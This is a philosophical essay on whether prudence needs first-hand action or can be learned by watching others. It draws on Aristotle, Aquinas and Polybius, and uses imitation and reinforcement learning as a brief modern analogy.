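# Learning by Acting and Learning by Watching as Conditions of Prudence

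## Prudence, experience and the difference between doing and watching

Prudence is the virtue of deliberating, judging and commanding well about what to do. The English word comes from the Latin *prudentia*, which translated the Greek *phronesis*. Many translators now render the Greek as "practical wisdom". The philosophical term is broader than the everyday one, which means caution. It covers both a statesman who picks the right moment for a risky treaty and a householder who turns down a bad loan.

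Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, that the young lack prudence because they lack experience. It is less clear what that experience must consist of. People can gain it by making decisions and living with the results, or by watching others decide, listening to them afterwards, or reading about people from the past. It is also unclear whether the second way can replace the first, wholly or in part. Engineers now face a version of this question, since they train some computer programs on records of what human experts did and others on the results of the programs' own attempts.

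### What prudence is

In Book 6 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle reaches his definition of prudence by considering the people who are thought to have it. Such a person deliberates well about what is good for himself, with a view to living well as a whole, whereas a doctor or a trainer would consider only health or strength. Aristotle's example is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Aristotle then defines prudence, roughly, as a settled capacity to act, guided by true reasoning, in matters of human good and bad.

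Prudence differs from theoretical knowledge because it involves deliberation. A geometer proves things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. Aristotle mentions Thales and Anaxagoras, two early philosophers who knew much that was difficult and remarkable but did not know what was to their own advantage.

Craft is harder to separate from prudence, since a builder also deals with things that could turn out one way or another. Aristotle argues that making aims at something beyond itself, such as a house, whereas good action is its own end. He adds that going wrong on purpose is better than going wrong by accident in a craft, but worse in matters of prudence. A potter who throws a crooked pot to show a pupil the fault, for example, is no worse a potter for it.

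The distinction limits what modern evidence can establish. Much of what researchers know about doing and watching comes from surgery, driving and board games, which are closer to craft than to the conduct of a life. Applying a finding about steering to prudence therefore takes further argument. But the gap is not absolute. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who developed Aristotle's account, allows in *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself* that medicine and navigation call for deliberation because their means are uncertain.

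No kind of experience is enough by itself to make someone prudent. Aristotle distinguishes prudence from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. A clever person with a bad goal is merely smart, and Aristotle concludes that nobody can be prudent without being good.

### Why Aristotle ties it to experience

Aristotle's main argument, in chapter 8 of *Book 6*, is that prudence requires experience. Young people become good at geometry but don't seem to become prudent, because prudence deals with particulars as well as general truths, and particulars "become familiar from experience", which takes a long time to gather. A person can go wrong about either: he may not know that heavy water is bad, or he may know it and fail to notice that the water in front of him is heavy. In chapter 7, Aristotle makes the same point with food. Someone who knows that light meats are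 wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less able to improve anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

To argue for doing, people usually quote a different passage, from the first chapter of *Book 2*. We become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and in the same way we become just by doing just actions. Playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, depending on whether they play well or badly, so practice alone doesn't guarantee skill, and the learner needs a teacher.

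This passage, the best-known text for learning by doing, is weaker evidence about prudence than it seems, because it is about moral virtues such as courage and temperance, with the crafts brought in for comparison. Prudence is an intellectual virtue, and the same chapter opens by saying that intellectual virtue grows mostly through teaching and therefore requires experience and time.

Scholars disagree about how sharply to separate the formation of good habits from the acquisition of prudence. In *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, Jimenez (2019) describes one camp, which includes John McDowell, for whom forming good habits already produces prudence, and another, represented by Terence Irwin, which keeps the two processes further apart. She thinks they are closely intertwined but contribute different things. Good habits give a person the right ends, and experience (*empeiria*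 in Greek) lets the person recognise those ends in a concrete situation and find means that work. She points to Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers, who have the experience without the good habits, with citizen soldiers, who have the habits without the experience. If she is right, Aristotle's examples of the builders and lyre players show that a person must act to acquire good ends, but they leave open how the person must gain knowledge of particulars.

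A third passage, in chapter 11 of *Book 6*, gives hearing its own role. Aristotle advises attending to the unproved sayings of experienced, older or prudent people no less than to proofs, because experience has given them an eye with which they see correctly. The listener gains something valuable without having had the speaker's experience, but gains the saying and not the eye that the experience formed.

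Aristotle does not say in any of these three places whose actions the experience must come from. Someone who only watches can become familiar with particulars. A clerk who takes the minutes of a city council for thirty years sees more particular decisions than most councillors, who serve for less time. Modern summaries tend to suggest either that the experience must come from doing or that watching could be enough. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says Aristotle held that prudence comes only through "lived experience", but the Greek texts above do not specify that the experience must be "lived". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* also leans towards doing, saying that general rules are not enough and that people need practice to acquire the deliberative, emotional and social skills to apply them. *Aristotle's empiricist theory of doxastic knowledge*, a journal article,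 instead bases prudence on observation, memory, experience and everyday reasoning, all of which a watcher could have.

Aristotle comes closest to rejecting learning by watching at the very end of the *Ethics*, where he discusses how to learn lawmaking. The sophists taught politics for a living but did not practise it, and Aristotle thinks they did not know what they were teaching. People do not become doctors from handbooks either, although handbooks are useful to those who already have experience. In *The Labors of Wisdom*, Jagannathan (2017) finds three levels of political knowledge in this discussion. The lowest is mere familiarity with politics, which lets a person tell, after the fact, whether a law has worked, much as an art critic can tell a good painting from a bad one. The next is experience, which lets a person work out beforehand what sort of law would suit what sort of situation.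 The highest is a full understanding of the principles. Jagannathan takes the sophists to show that familiarity can exist without practical engagement, while experience, it seems, cannot.

This is a good reason to think that watching falls short, but not a conclusive one. Reading collections of laws is a limited kind of watching, and someone who fails to learn politics that way might still learn it by watching a statesman closely for years. Jagannathan also discusses Aristotle's example of medical experience in the *Metaphysics*, which if anything supports the opposite view. In that example, having experience means having the judgment that a certain remedy helped Callias when he had this fever, and also Socrates and many others, each taken individually. An assistant who watched the physician treat all these patients could form that judgment just as well as the physician.

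### Four things a doer has

"Doing" covers several things at once. A person who acts normally makes a choice, carries it out, deals with the situations it creates, and bears the consequences. A watcher may do none of these, but a person can also do some without the others, and there is no reason to assume that people learn equally from each.

The first difference between doer and watcher is that only the doer makes the choice, and Aristotle draws this distinction himself. He defines choice as desire shaped by deliberation and says it can only concern the future, so nobody chooses to have sacked Troy. Someone who reads about the siege can therefore judge the Greeks' decisions but cannot make them. Aristotle uses "understanding" in a special sense for the ability to judge well what somebody else says about the matters prudence deals with. Understanding only judges, whereas prudence issues commands.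 According to the notes in *Treatise on Prudence*, Aquinas later made command, the act by which reason applies a judgment to action, the chief act of prudence. A reader can stop the story before the decision and ask what he would do. This is a useful exercise that recovers some of what the chooser had, but the reader can leave the question half answered and read on.

Aristotle also considers why anyone should become prudent when they could obey people who already are, as sick people follow a doctor without studying medicine. Later in the same chapter, he observes that people who do what the law requires unwillingly or in ignorance are not just for having done it. A good person acts from choice and for the sake of the action itself. On this view, someone who spent a lifetime acting correctly on another person's instructions would still lack prudence, even if those actions turned out well.

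Choosing what to do is separate from carrying it out. A passenger who reads the map and calls out the turns chooses the route, but the driver carries out the choice. A junior surgeon who cuts where a senior surgeon points is carrying out someone else's choice. Execution teaches timing and touch, as is obvious with the lyre. In the affairs that prudence deals with, it may teach something else, such as how hard it is to say something unwelcome in a meeting, even after deciding beforehand to say it.

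The third difference is that someone who watches an expert sees only the situations the expert gets into. A good lyre player seldom comes in late, so a pupil who has only listened to good playing has rarely heard how to recover from it. When the pupil starts to play, mistakes lead to situations the teacher never got into, which are the ones the pupil knows least about. In machine learning this produces compounding error, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. Someone who learns by acting meets such situations even when nothing is at stake, so a flight simulator can supply them.

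Learning the outcome of a venture is different from bearing it. Someone watching can find out that a venture failed without losing any money. A trustee who invests another family's savings doesn't lose money either, despite having chosen, acted and dealt with everything that followed. Aristotle gives some reason to doubt the natural assumption that people learn more when the loss is their own. He says that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgments about what to do, though they don't affect judgments about triangles. If so, a bystander with nothing to gain or lose might sometimes see better than the person involved.

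Simply comparing people who did a thing with people who watched it therefore proves little, because the two groups may differ in all four respects and usually differ in how closely they paid attention. The informative comparisons hold most of these factors fixed.

### Copying a driver and learning from a score

Machine learning offers such cases, because engineers decide exactly what a program receives during training. To explain the basic terms, suppose that a woman learning to drive spends one month in the passenger seat watching her father, and a second month at the wheel, alone except for an examiner in the back who calls out marks but never gives advice.

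She is trying to acquire what engineers call a policy, which is a rule that selects an action in each situation. Her policy is whatever turns the view through the windscreen into a movement of the wheel or the pedals. A program's policy is often a neural network, a large mathematical function containing many numbers that training adjusts.

If someone recorded her father's driving in the first month, the recording would be a demonstration, meaning a record of the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took. For a car, this might be camera footage together with the angle of the steering wheel at each instant. Imitation learning trains a policy from such demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that the program is adjusted according to the difference between what it does and what the expert did. In the simplest version,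 behavior cloning, the demonstrations are fixed in advance. The program repeatedly receives a moment of the footage, predicts how the father steered, and adjusts itself towards what he did. It never moves a car while it is learning, so its predictions don't affect what it sees next until it drives.

The second month resembles reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on numerical rewards that follow actions. Santana describes a human expert who gives positive rewards for desirable behaviour and negative ones for undesirable behaviour, but a computer can also calculate the reward, for instance from how far the car went without leaving its lane. The examiner's mark carries less information than the father's example in one respect, because the learner finds out only how well she did and must try something else to discover what she should have done.

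Both imitation learning and reinforcement learning can be done by watching or by doing. Whether a learner copies an expert or follows a score is a separate question from whether it learns from self-generated data, that is, from records of situations which its own actions led to. Behavior cloning is roughly a form of watching, since during training the program has none of the four things that a doer has. But Santana also covers Dataset Aggregation, an interactive extension of behavior cloning in which the learner drives and the expert supplies the right action for the situations that the learner got itself into. This is still imitation, yet the learner meets the results of its own mistakes. Conversely, a program can do reinforcement learning on a log of somebody else's driving, so long as the log includes the rewards.

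The second question has lately attracted large claims. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, contrast an era of human data, in which programs learned from what people had written and done, with a coming era in which programs will acquire superhuman abilities mainly from experience. They define experience, as quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), as data "generated by the agent interacting with its environment". This definition excludes watching an expert, so nobody can use it to show that watching is inferior. Aristotle doesn't restrict *empeiria* in this way in the passages on prudence. The definition also doesn't require the agent to have anything at stake. A program that receives a reward of minus one for leaving the road satisfies it, but people dispute whether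 that number affects the program in anything like the way a repair bill affects a car's owner.

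## Aquinas on teaching, memory and the practice of commanding

Aristotle left open whether the experience that prudence needs must come from one's own actions. Aquinas comes closer to an answer in a brief reply to the objection that people can lose prudence by forgetting, since this experience is made up of memories. He replies that it comes "not from memory alone, but also from the practice of commanding aright". If he is right, someone who has only watched and remembered many decisions still lacks part of the experience that prudence needs.

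The remark is in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas's unfinished survey of theology, which he began in about 1265. He divides the work into questions and the questions into articles. In each article he lists objections to his own view, cites an authority against them, gives his answer and replies to the objections. Two of the most important passages here are replies, in which he says little more than he needs to answer the objection. His questions on prudence include no article on whether a person could become prudent by watching others, so any argument on that point must be a reconstruction.

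### Counsel, judgment and command

In Question 47, article 8 (1920 English translation, New Advent), Aquinas distinguishes three acts of reason concerned with action. Counsel inquires into what could be done, judgment assesses what the inquiry has found, and command applies the result to action. Suppose a woman discovers that her business partner has been hiding losses. She considers confronting him, calling in an accountant, or waiting for the annual accounts, which is counsel. She concludes that she should confront him this week, which is judgment. She may do both well and still not confront him, because command is a separate act.

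Aquinas calls command the chief act of prudence because it is closest to the goal of practical reason, which is action. He supports this with Aristotle's remark about deliberate mistakes. A craftsman who spoils his work on purpose has judged correctly, and good judgment perfects a craft. Someone who knowingly acts badly may also have judged correctly, but has failed to command. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, an earlier question of the *Summa*, Aquinas draws the contrast differently, saying that a craft gives a person only the ability to do good work, whereas prudence gives both the ability and its use.

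Aquinas uses "command" for something everyone does. To the objection that only rulers command, he replies that a man also commands himself, insofar as his reason directs his lower powers. He compares the ruler's prudence to the skill of a master craftsman and the subject's to that of a manual worker. Even obedience requires some self-direction. In *Of The Subjective Parts Of Prudence*, Aquinas says that people under orders, unlike inanimate things, also move themselves because they have free will. Since every adult has had some practice in commanding, the useful comparison is between someone who has commanded in a certain kind of affair and someone who has only seen others do so.

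Command also differs from the other things a doer normally has, such as a stake in the outcome. It comes after choice and puts the choice into effect, but Aquinas's account does not require the person who commands to bear the loss if the action fails.

### What a person can learn from others

Aquinas gives teaching a large role. In article 15 of Question 47, he asks whether people have prudence by nature and answers that they have it by teaching and experience. He separates general principles from particulars. People know the most basic practical principles naturally, he says, and acquire the less basic ones either by discovery through experience or through teaching. A teacher can therefore take the place of one's own experience in learning these general principles.

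Aquinas is less explicit about particulars. He argues that some people are naturally inclined towards the right ends, because the ends of human life are fixed. The means to those ends vary endlessly with people and affairs, so nobody can know them by nature. People must therefore learn the means somehow, but the article does not settle whether they can learn them from others.

Question 49, *Of Each Quasi-integral Part Of Prudence*, covers eight components that must work together for prudence to act perfectly. The first is memory. Prudence relies on what is true in most cases, which people learn through experience, and experience comes from many memories. Aquinas also gives advice on remembering that someone who had only watched others act could follow: attaching an unusual image to the thing, putting one's memories in order, caring about what one wants to retain, and thinking about it often.

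The third component is docility, which is readiness to be taught by others. Particular matters of action vary infinitely, so no one can consider them all, and considering even a good number takes a long time. People are therefore "in very great need of being taught by others", especially by the old. Aristotle had advised listening to experienced people, but Aquinas makes the readiness to listen part of prudence. He adds that even the learned need docility, because nobody is self-sufficient in matters of prudence. A person can fail at it by neglecting what the learned teach, through laziness, or by despising that teaching, through pride.

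This argument for docility counts against the view that everyone must learn from his own decisions. A person can marry, change careers or settle an inheritance only a few times. If prudence required first-hand experience of every kind of case, nobody would live long enough to acquire it. Aquinas says in Question 47 that experience reduces the infinity of particulars to a finite number that usually occur, but one person's decisions might not be enough to show which ones those are.

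Shrewdness, the fourth component, is the ability to reach a right estimate quickly and by oneself. Aquinas says it is sometimes necessary, as when someone has to act at short notice. In his example, taken from Aristotle, someone sees that two men are friends and infers that they share an enemy.

The distinction between docility and shrewdness is different from the distinction between learning by watching and learning by doing. Docility and shrewdness are both ways of acquiring a correct opinion about what to do, the first from another person and the second by oneself, and neither puts that opinion into practice. The man who works out that the two friends share an enemy reaches his conclusion unaided, but he is still a spectator. An apprentice who does exactly what his master tells him is learning from another person while acting.

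### The argument from command

These texts support an argument that watching is not enough to acquire prudence. Prudence consists chiefly in commanding well, and people form a habit by repeating the acts that belong to it. Watching someone else command is not commanding, so a person who only watches will not form the habit of commanding well.

Aquinas states outright that command is the chief act of prudence. He comes close to the claim about habits in article 14 of Question 47, where he says that the exercise of acts causes acquired prudence, the kind people form for themselves over time, but he doesn't draw the conclusion about watchers.

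Aquinas explains how acts form habits in an earlier part of *The Summa Theologica* (Aquinas, 1947 edition). Fire never gets used to heating things, because nothing in it is acted on when it heats them. Human beings can form habits because one of their powers can move another. Reason presents something to the appetite, the appetite moves towards it, and many such movements form a lasting disposition. One act can't produce a moral virtue, because the appetite is inclined towards many things and reason can't overcome all these inclinations at once, just as fire takes time to kindle wood.

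Acquiring prudence probably takes many acts, even though prudence is a virtue of the intellect, which can learn faster than the appetite. Aquinas says that a single proof can give a person lasting knowledge of its conclusion, although probable opinions take many acts and memory needs repetition. But practical questions rarely admit of proof, and prudence also depends on the appetite. These reasons don't yet settle which acts prudence requires.

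A person who follows a city council's debates can work out before each vote what he would do, then compare his answer with what happens. He deliberates and judges for himself each time. The statement that acquired prudence comes from the exercise of acts doesn't rule out his acquiring it this way, since counsel and judgment are also acts of prudence. But the reply about forgetting does count against him, because it specifies the practice of commanding.

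The Latin of that reply, printed beside the English in Aquinas, has no word for "also". Translated literally, it reads that prudence gets its experience not from memory alone, but from the practice of commanding rightly. This could mean that practice is the real source and memory a minor one. But the translators' "also" seems fair, since "alone" implies that memory contributes something and Question 49 counts memory among the parts of prudence. The practice of commanding is necessary on either reading.

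Aquinas argues that passion, rather than forgetting, directly corrupts prudence, because forgetting destroys only knowledge and prudence also involves the appetite. He cites biblical warnings about beauty and bribes. A magistrate who takes a bribe may still remember every case he has heard. This is good evidence that prudence requires more than remembering cases, but weaker evidence that only practice can supply the rest, because a good upbringing or a calm temperament might also lead someone to resist bribes. Aquinas himself says that old people tend to be more prudent partly because age calms the passions and partly because they have long experience.

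Aquinas also says in *Of The Virtues Which Are Connected With Prudence* that people acquire good counsel, good judgment and good command from different causes, and that one sometimes occurs without another. If so, we cannot assume that long practice in judging will produce the ability to command. Watching may still help, but anyone who thinks that judging other people's cases is enough to learn command has to show why.

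The word "aright" also raises a difficulty. Practice in commanding badly presumably doesn't form prudence, but a beginner who could be relied on to command well would seem to have prudence already. This difficulty can be answered from Aquinas's general account of habits, in which the acts that come before a habit have a source better than the habit itself, such as reason in the case of moral virtue. A beginner can therefore sometimes command rightly before he is disposed to do so regularly. He could also take an older person's advice and supply only the command himself, in which case docility would be part of how people learn by acting.

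### The objection from docility

Docility still seems to count against the argument. Aquinas says everyone needs teaching, for particular matters as well as for general rules, and he doesn't present it as a second-best method for people who lack experience of their own. If the old can pass on what they have learned about particulars, their experience might seem able to replace the learner's.

The natural reply is that teaching can supply counsel and judgment but not command. An uncle can tell his niece which course is best and why, and she may come to see this as clearly as he does, but he can't carry out her decision for her. If he orders her to act, she still has to direct herself to obey.

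Love (2019), in *Aquinas's ‘Integral Parts of Prudence’ as a Resource for Human Formation*, sets out a grouping that supports this reply, because it places docility with knowledge rather than command. Love reports that Aquinas assigns docility and shrewdness to acquiring knowledge, memory and understanding to possessing it, and reasoning to using it. Aquinas assigns the other three components to command: foresight, which orders means to an end; circumspection, which takes account of circumstances; and caution, which avoids the evils that may accompany a good action. The notes in *Treatise on Prudence* also count the first five components as cognitive and the last three as belonging to command.

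The division is not this neat. Love thinks deliberation uses all eight components, including the ones assigned to command, and Aquinas says that foresight involves right counsel and right judgment as well as right command. Much of what goes into commanding well can also be taught. Aquinas's example of circumspection is a man who shows signs of affection to win someone's love, which is a suitable means unless the other person suspects flattery, and a friend can warn him about that beforehand.

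The friend can't notice the suspicion when it appears unless he is in the room. Love makes the related point that a person may meet new circumstances or obstacles between deciding and acting, and so may need circumspection and caution again. This defends the argument better than the bare claim that nobody can command on another's behalf, because advice comes before the action and the situation can change while the person is acting on it. A spectator in the room might see the change just as well, but he is at a disadvantage because he doesn't have to adjust what he is doing in response.

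The learner also contributes more than the objection assumes. Aquinas says that people who need others to guide them can, if they have grace, at least recognise that they need advice and tell good advice from bad. Deciding whom to ask and when to follow the answer is itself a practical decision that a person can make well or badly. Aquinas holds elsewhere in the *Summa* that a good deed done on another's counsel and not one's own is not yet quite perfect.

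The reply to the objection therefore succeeds in a limited form. Teaching can, and for most people must, supply much of what a prudent person knows, including some of what he needs while acting. But Aquinas gives no sign that it can supply the habit of putting that knowledge into effect. Consistent with this, he gives detailed advice for improving the memory but, as Love observes, no comparable exercises for the other components, which Love suggests practising.

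### Judging well and failing to command

Aquinas describes someone who has the knowledge without the habit. In article 13 of Question 47, he asks whether sinners can be prudent and distinguishes three kinds of prudence.

A person with false prudence finds effective ways to a bad end. Aquinas calls a robber who plans his robberies well "prudent" only by analogy. True prudence is imperfect when its end is good but limited to some particular business, as with a prudent merchant or sailor. Good deliberation in surgery or driving would presumably belong here too. True prudence is also imperfect when a person deliberates and judges well, even about life as a whole, "but fails to make an effective command". A person with perfect prudence deliberates, judges and commands rightly with a view to the good of their whole life, and only this is prudence without qualification.

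The case of the person who judges well without commanding is the most directly relevant to learning by watching. If the argument from command is right, a lifelong spectator would judge excellently but fail to act on his decisions, and this person seems to fit that description. At the least, the case shows that Aquinas thinks judgment about one's whole life can exist without effective command.

He is not clear evidence that watching produces this result, though, because Aquinas explains the failure differently, saying that prudence which fails in its chief act exists only in the wicked. (The notes in *Treatise on Prudence* are looser and attribute good judgment without command to both the good and the wicked.) Love's summary of the related vices supports this explanation. Inconstancy is failing to command what one has rightly judged because something excessively pleasing has intervened. Negligence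 comes from the lack of a prompt will. A man who resolves to stop seeing a married woman and visits her again that evening fails because desire has overcome his judgment, not because he needs more practice at making decisions in general.

A decent person who has read widely but never had to decide anything important is a different case, because she isn't wicked and no passion has corrupted her judgment. Aquinas doesn't discuss her in this article. The closest he comes is saying that the young can't have acquired prudence because it takes experience and time, which would apply to her if that experience must include commanding. If she failed, it would be from inexperience. She might hesitate too long, or become flustered when the first step went wrong. The argument from command works only if such failures are real and common. That is partly a factual question, which the distinction among three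 kinds of prudence can't settle.

### The baptized child

The argument so far concerns acquired prudence. Aquinas also believes in infused prudence, which God gives directly along with grace, so a person can have prudence without having done anything.

He reaches it in article 14 of Question 47, where he asks whether everyone who has grace has prudence. He answers yes, because whoever has grace has charity, whoever has charity has all the other virtues, and prudence is a virtue. One objection is that many young people have grace, while Aristotle says that the young are not obviously prudent. Aquinas replies that Aristotle's point holds for acquired prudence, which the young can't have either as a habit or in act. Baptized children who haven't yet reached the use of reason do have infused prudence as a habit, though they can't exercise it.

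Such a child has never deliberated, judged or commanded. If she nevertheless has prudence, then having acted can't be part of what prudence is. Some descriptions do require a particular past. Nobody can be a veteran without having served, however well he shoots. But although people normally get strong by exercise, someone who woke up strong one morning would really be strong. The child's case suggests that prudence is like strength, and that people normally acquire it through their own acts.

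The inference is a little too quick, because infused and acquired prudence may be too different for one to show what the other is. Love points out that for Aquinas they belong to different species. They direct a person to different goods by different rules, divine law for infused prudence and human reason for acquired prudence. The child's virtue is therefore different from the experienced statesman's, though both are called prudence, and a critic could say that the statesman's kind still includes a history of action in its definition.

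Aquinas's discussion of habits helps answer whether prudence by definition requires a history of commanding. He gives two reasons why God infuses habits. Some habits direct people to an end beyond human nature, so nothing else could produce them. But God sometimes also infuses habits that people could have acquired naturally, in order to show his power. For example, the apostles received a knowledge of Scripture and of languages that others can gain, less perfectly, by study or custom. Aquinas compares this to God restoring someone's health without the natural cause. The habit is the same in kind and differs only in how it is acquired. Aquinas doesn't apply the point to acquired prudence, but nothing in the passage rules that out. If God could give someone the same prudence a statesman has, without any practice, a history of commanding would not be part of its definition.

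The general definition of virtue that Aquinas borrows from Augustine fits this reading. Miner (2018), in *Infused virtue as virtue simply*, quotes it as a good quality of mind by which one lives rightly, which no one uses badly, and "which God works in us without us". Love explains that the last phrase applies only to infused virtue. Without that phrase, the definition also covers acquired virtue, and it describes what a virtue does but not how anyone came to have it.

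The child has learned neither by watching nor by acting, and the exception that Aquinas allows depends on God, so the case doesn't show that watching can make someone prudent. It does show that a prudent person who never acted is not a contradiction in terms, as a veteran who never served would be. The argument from command must therefore rest on a causal claim, which evidence can support or undermine, that ordinarily only practice in commanding produces the habit of commanding well.

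Aquinas also limits what infused prudence can do. The child has the habit but cannot exercise it until she can reason, and then she can exercise it in matters necessary for salvation. Everyone with grace has the diligence that these matters require. Aquinas distinguishes this from a fuller diligence, by which a person can provide for himself and others in all the affairs of human life. Not everyone with grace has the fuller kind, so a devout father may have infused prudence and still manage the family farm badly.

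Practice matters even for infused prudence, although the virtue comes before the practice. Aquinas says that it "merits increase" by practice until it becomes perfect, and he quotes the Letter to the Hebrews on people whose senses custom has trained to tell good from evil. The word "merits" suggests that the growth is a reward, so it may not happen in the way that repetition builds an acquired habit. In his discussion of habits, Aquinas says that acts that come from an infused habit strengthen it without causing a new one, as medicine may strengthen a man who is already healthy.

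Scholars disagree about how much acquired prudence a person with grace still needs, a dispute Love surveys. Angela McKay Knobel argues that infused prudence directs only decisions about what is necessary for salvation, so Christians need acquired prudence for everything else. Bill Mattison argues that people living under grace can't have the acquired cardinal virtues at all, because those virtues aim at a merely natural end. Richard Conrad thinks acquired and infused virtues complement each other. According to *Aquinas on the Unity of Perfect Moral Virtue* (1998), Aquinas affirms that acquired and infused moral virtues can coexist and that the acquired ones make virtuous action easier, but doesn't explain precisely how they work together. Knobel's reading fits the distinction between two sorts of diligence well. Mattison's makes it harder to say what the devout farmer lacks, although Love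 reports that Mattison, too, accepts that the psychological structures needed for acquired virtue persist under grace.

Love also mentions a case in which an adult recovers one kind of prudence without the other. Serious sin removes infused prudence, and repentance restores it, but repentance doesn't restore a habit of acquired prudence that the person has lost or weakened by sinning. A man who repents after gambling for ten years would recover the infused virtue with grace, but he would have to relearn how to manage a household's money, which on Aquinas's account would take time and practice.

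## Generals and readers of history

If Aquinas is right about command, a lifelong spectator lacks something that prudence needs. But some first-hand experience is ruinous, so it doesn't follow that people should seek it out. The Greek historian Polybius, who wrote in the second century BC, argued that people should learn from other people's misfortunes whenever they can. This is probably the strongest older case for learning without acting. Polybius himself had first-hand experience of politics. *Polybius*, a reference entry, describes him as a leading figure in the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, until the Romans deported him after defeating Perseus of Macedon in 168 BC.

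### The defeat of Regulus

Polybius makes his case in the first book of his *Histories*, after describing a disaster in the first war between Rome and Carthage. In 256 BC the Roman consul Marcus Regulus landed in North Africa and kept 15,000 infantry and 500 cavalry there. The Carthaginian generals camped on a hill, where they could not use their elephants and cavalry, and Regulus beat them. He then offered Carthage peace on such harsh terms that its leaders refused, although the city was starving.

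Xanthippus, a Spartan-trained soldier, arrived soon afterwards with a group of mercenaries. He had not seen the battle on the hill, but after hearing how it had gone and considering what cavalry and elephants remained, he concluded that Carthage had lost because its generals were inexperienced. The generals let him take command, and he fought the next battle on level ground. About 2,000 Romans escaped. The Carthaginians captured Regulus and some 500 men who had fled with him.

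Polybius thinks readers should learn from this to distrust fortune, above all when they are succeeding. In Ian Scott-Kilvert's translation, reproduced in *Learning from the Mistakes of Others* (2021), a person's own errors provide "a more striking demonstration" and other people's "a less painful one". Polybius argues that nobody should choose to learn from their own errors if they can avoid it, because doing so involves great pain and danger. He concludes that the best education for real life is the experience people gain from serious history, the only thing that makes them good judges of what is best without harming them.

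Polybius concedes that people's own errors teach more vividly, but argues that learning from the errors of others does them less harm. He promises only that readers will become good judges, which in Aquinas's terms covers judgment but not command. Someone who has learned from Regulus to distrust fortune may still press on after two victories. But Polybius calls what readers gain "experience", so he doesn't think that people must take part in events to have experience of them.

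He goes further in his preface, translated in *Polybius Book 1.1-6, 62-64*. There he says historians agree that history is the best education for a political career, and that reminders of others' misfortunes are the only way to learn to bear changes of fortune with dignity. "Only" seems too strong, since he later says people can also learn from their own misfortunes. He makes a better argument in a passage from book 3, excerpted in Parallel Narratives' *Polybius*. Knowledge of the past might be merely a graceful accomplishment for someone who was self-sufficient in every event, but nobody is, so everyone needs it. Aquinas's case for docility also starts from the premise that nobody is self-sufficient.

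### The historian who stayed in Athens

In book 12, Polybius seems to take the opposite side. He attacks Timaeus, an earlier historian who spent nearly fifty years in Athens and admitted that he had no experience of active service or firsthand knowledge of places. Timaeus thought that access to the works of earlier writers qualified him to write history. Polybius replies that looking at old paintings does not make someone a painter. He also describes doctors who know the theory of disease but are as useless to a patient as people who have never opened a medical book, and he compares them to pilots who steer by book.

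Polybius's best evidence is the work of the historian Ephorus, who understood war at sea but not on land. Readers can learn much that is useful from Ephorus's accounts of naval battles. His account of the land battle of Mantinea looks just as expert, but anyone who learns the ground and follows the troop movements he describes will find that the movements make no sense. Polybius concludes that people without experience of war or politics can't write well about either, and that their books have no practical use. He ranks the study of documents as the least important of the historian's three tasks, below seeing places and knowing political affairs.

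*Timaeus, Aristotle, and Polybius' degrees of truth* (2024) discusses the view that Polybius wrote book 12 mainly to describe the historian's task and less to criticise Timaeus. If so, he meant his standard for historians to apply to everyone. Some caution about that standard is still reasonable, because Polybius, a former politician, could expect to meet it and Timaeus could not.

Book 12 is weaker evidence for learning by doing than it first appears. Polybius wants a writer on war to have been in the field and risked his life, but not necessarily to have commanded. He prefers accounts based on participation, "active or passive", to those based on reports. An aide who carried a general's orders for ten years but never gave any himself would meet this standard.

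### Whether Polybius contradicts himself

In *Polybius' Classroom*, a dissertation on Polybius's view of practical education, Moore points out that Polybius calls history the best preparation for public life, yet elsewhere suggests that personal experience teaches more effectively. The two claims are consistent if "best" takes account of the danger of learning from experience. Studying history could be the better method overall, even if it teaches somewhat less, because it doesn't risk the student's life.

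It also helps that the passage on Regulus is about readers, whereas book 12 is mostly about writers. Perhaps the reader doesn't need to have fought if the writer has. An experienced writer knows which details decided a battle and includes them, which would explain why Ephorus is useful on naval battles but useless on Mantinea.

This doesn't deal with the doctors, however, who are readers and fail when they have to treat someone. If the comparison holds, someone who has only read history should fail when he has to lead an army. Polybius also argues that a man who knows nothing of war can't properly question a soldier about a battle, because the questions guide what the soldier remembers. Such a man would not understand the battle if he were there: "even if present he is in a sense not present". He is therefore unlikely to get much from a written account of one.

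A fuller reconciliation is that people need some practice of their own before they can make good use of a record of other people's deeds. Polybius's story about Xanthippus supports this. The Carthaginian generals took part in the battle on the hill but didn't see why they had lost. Xanthippus only heard about it, but he had enough military experience to find the cause in the report. His success counts against a simple preference for doing over hearing, and against the idea that anyone can learn enough from a report alone.

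Polybius thinks a bare fact may interest readers but doesn't benefit them unless they also learn why an action succeeded or failed and apply this to similar circumstances in their own time. They can then foresee what is coming and take precautions. Deciding which circumstances are similar is the hard part, and this seems to be where practice comes in. A commander may know that cavalry wins on level ground and still misjudge whether the field in front of him is level enough, as Aristotle's man misjudges whether water is heavy. Polybius says much the same about speeches. Precepts can hardly convey which arguments suit an occasion, but people can get some idea of it by reasoning from their own experience.

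Polybius never says outright that only experienced readers benefit, and his preface, which recommends history as an education for politics, seems meant to include people who haven't begun a career. The reconciliation is plausible, but it goes beyond what he wrote. It also doesn't settle how much practice is enough. Polybius admits that historians can hardly have taken part in every kind of event, and asks that they have experience of the most important and the most common. If the same holds for readers, a few ordinary campaigns might prepare an officer to learn about the unusual ones from books.

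### Aristotle on collections of laws and foreign wars

Aristotle states outright what Polybius leaves implicit. At the end of the *Ethics*, he says that collections of laws and constitutions are useful to people who can judge what is good or bad in them and which laws suit which circumstances. People who read them without a "practised faculty" will not judge rightly unless they have a natural gift, though he concedes that they may become "more intelligent in such matters". The Greek for "more intelligent" is related to his term for understanding, which judges but doesn't command. Inexperienced readers may therefore become better critics of legislation without becoming able to legislate.

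Aristotle still sees a use for records. In the next few lines he proposes to study what preserves and destroys states by using the constitutions he has collected.

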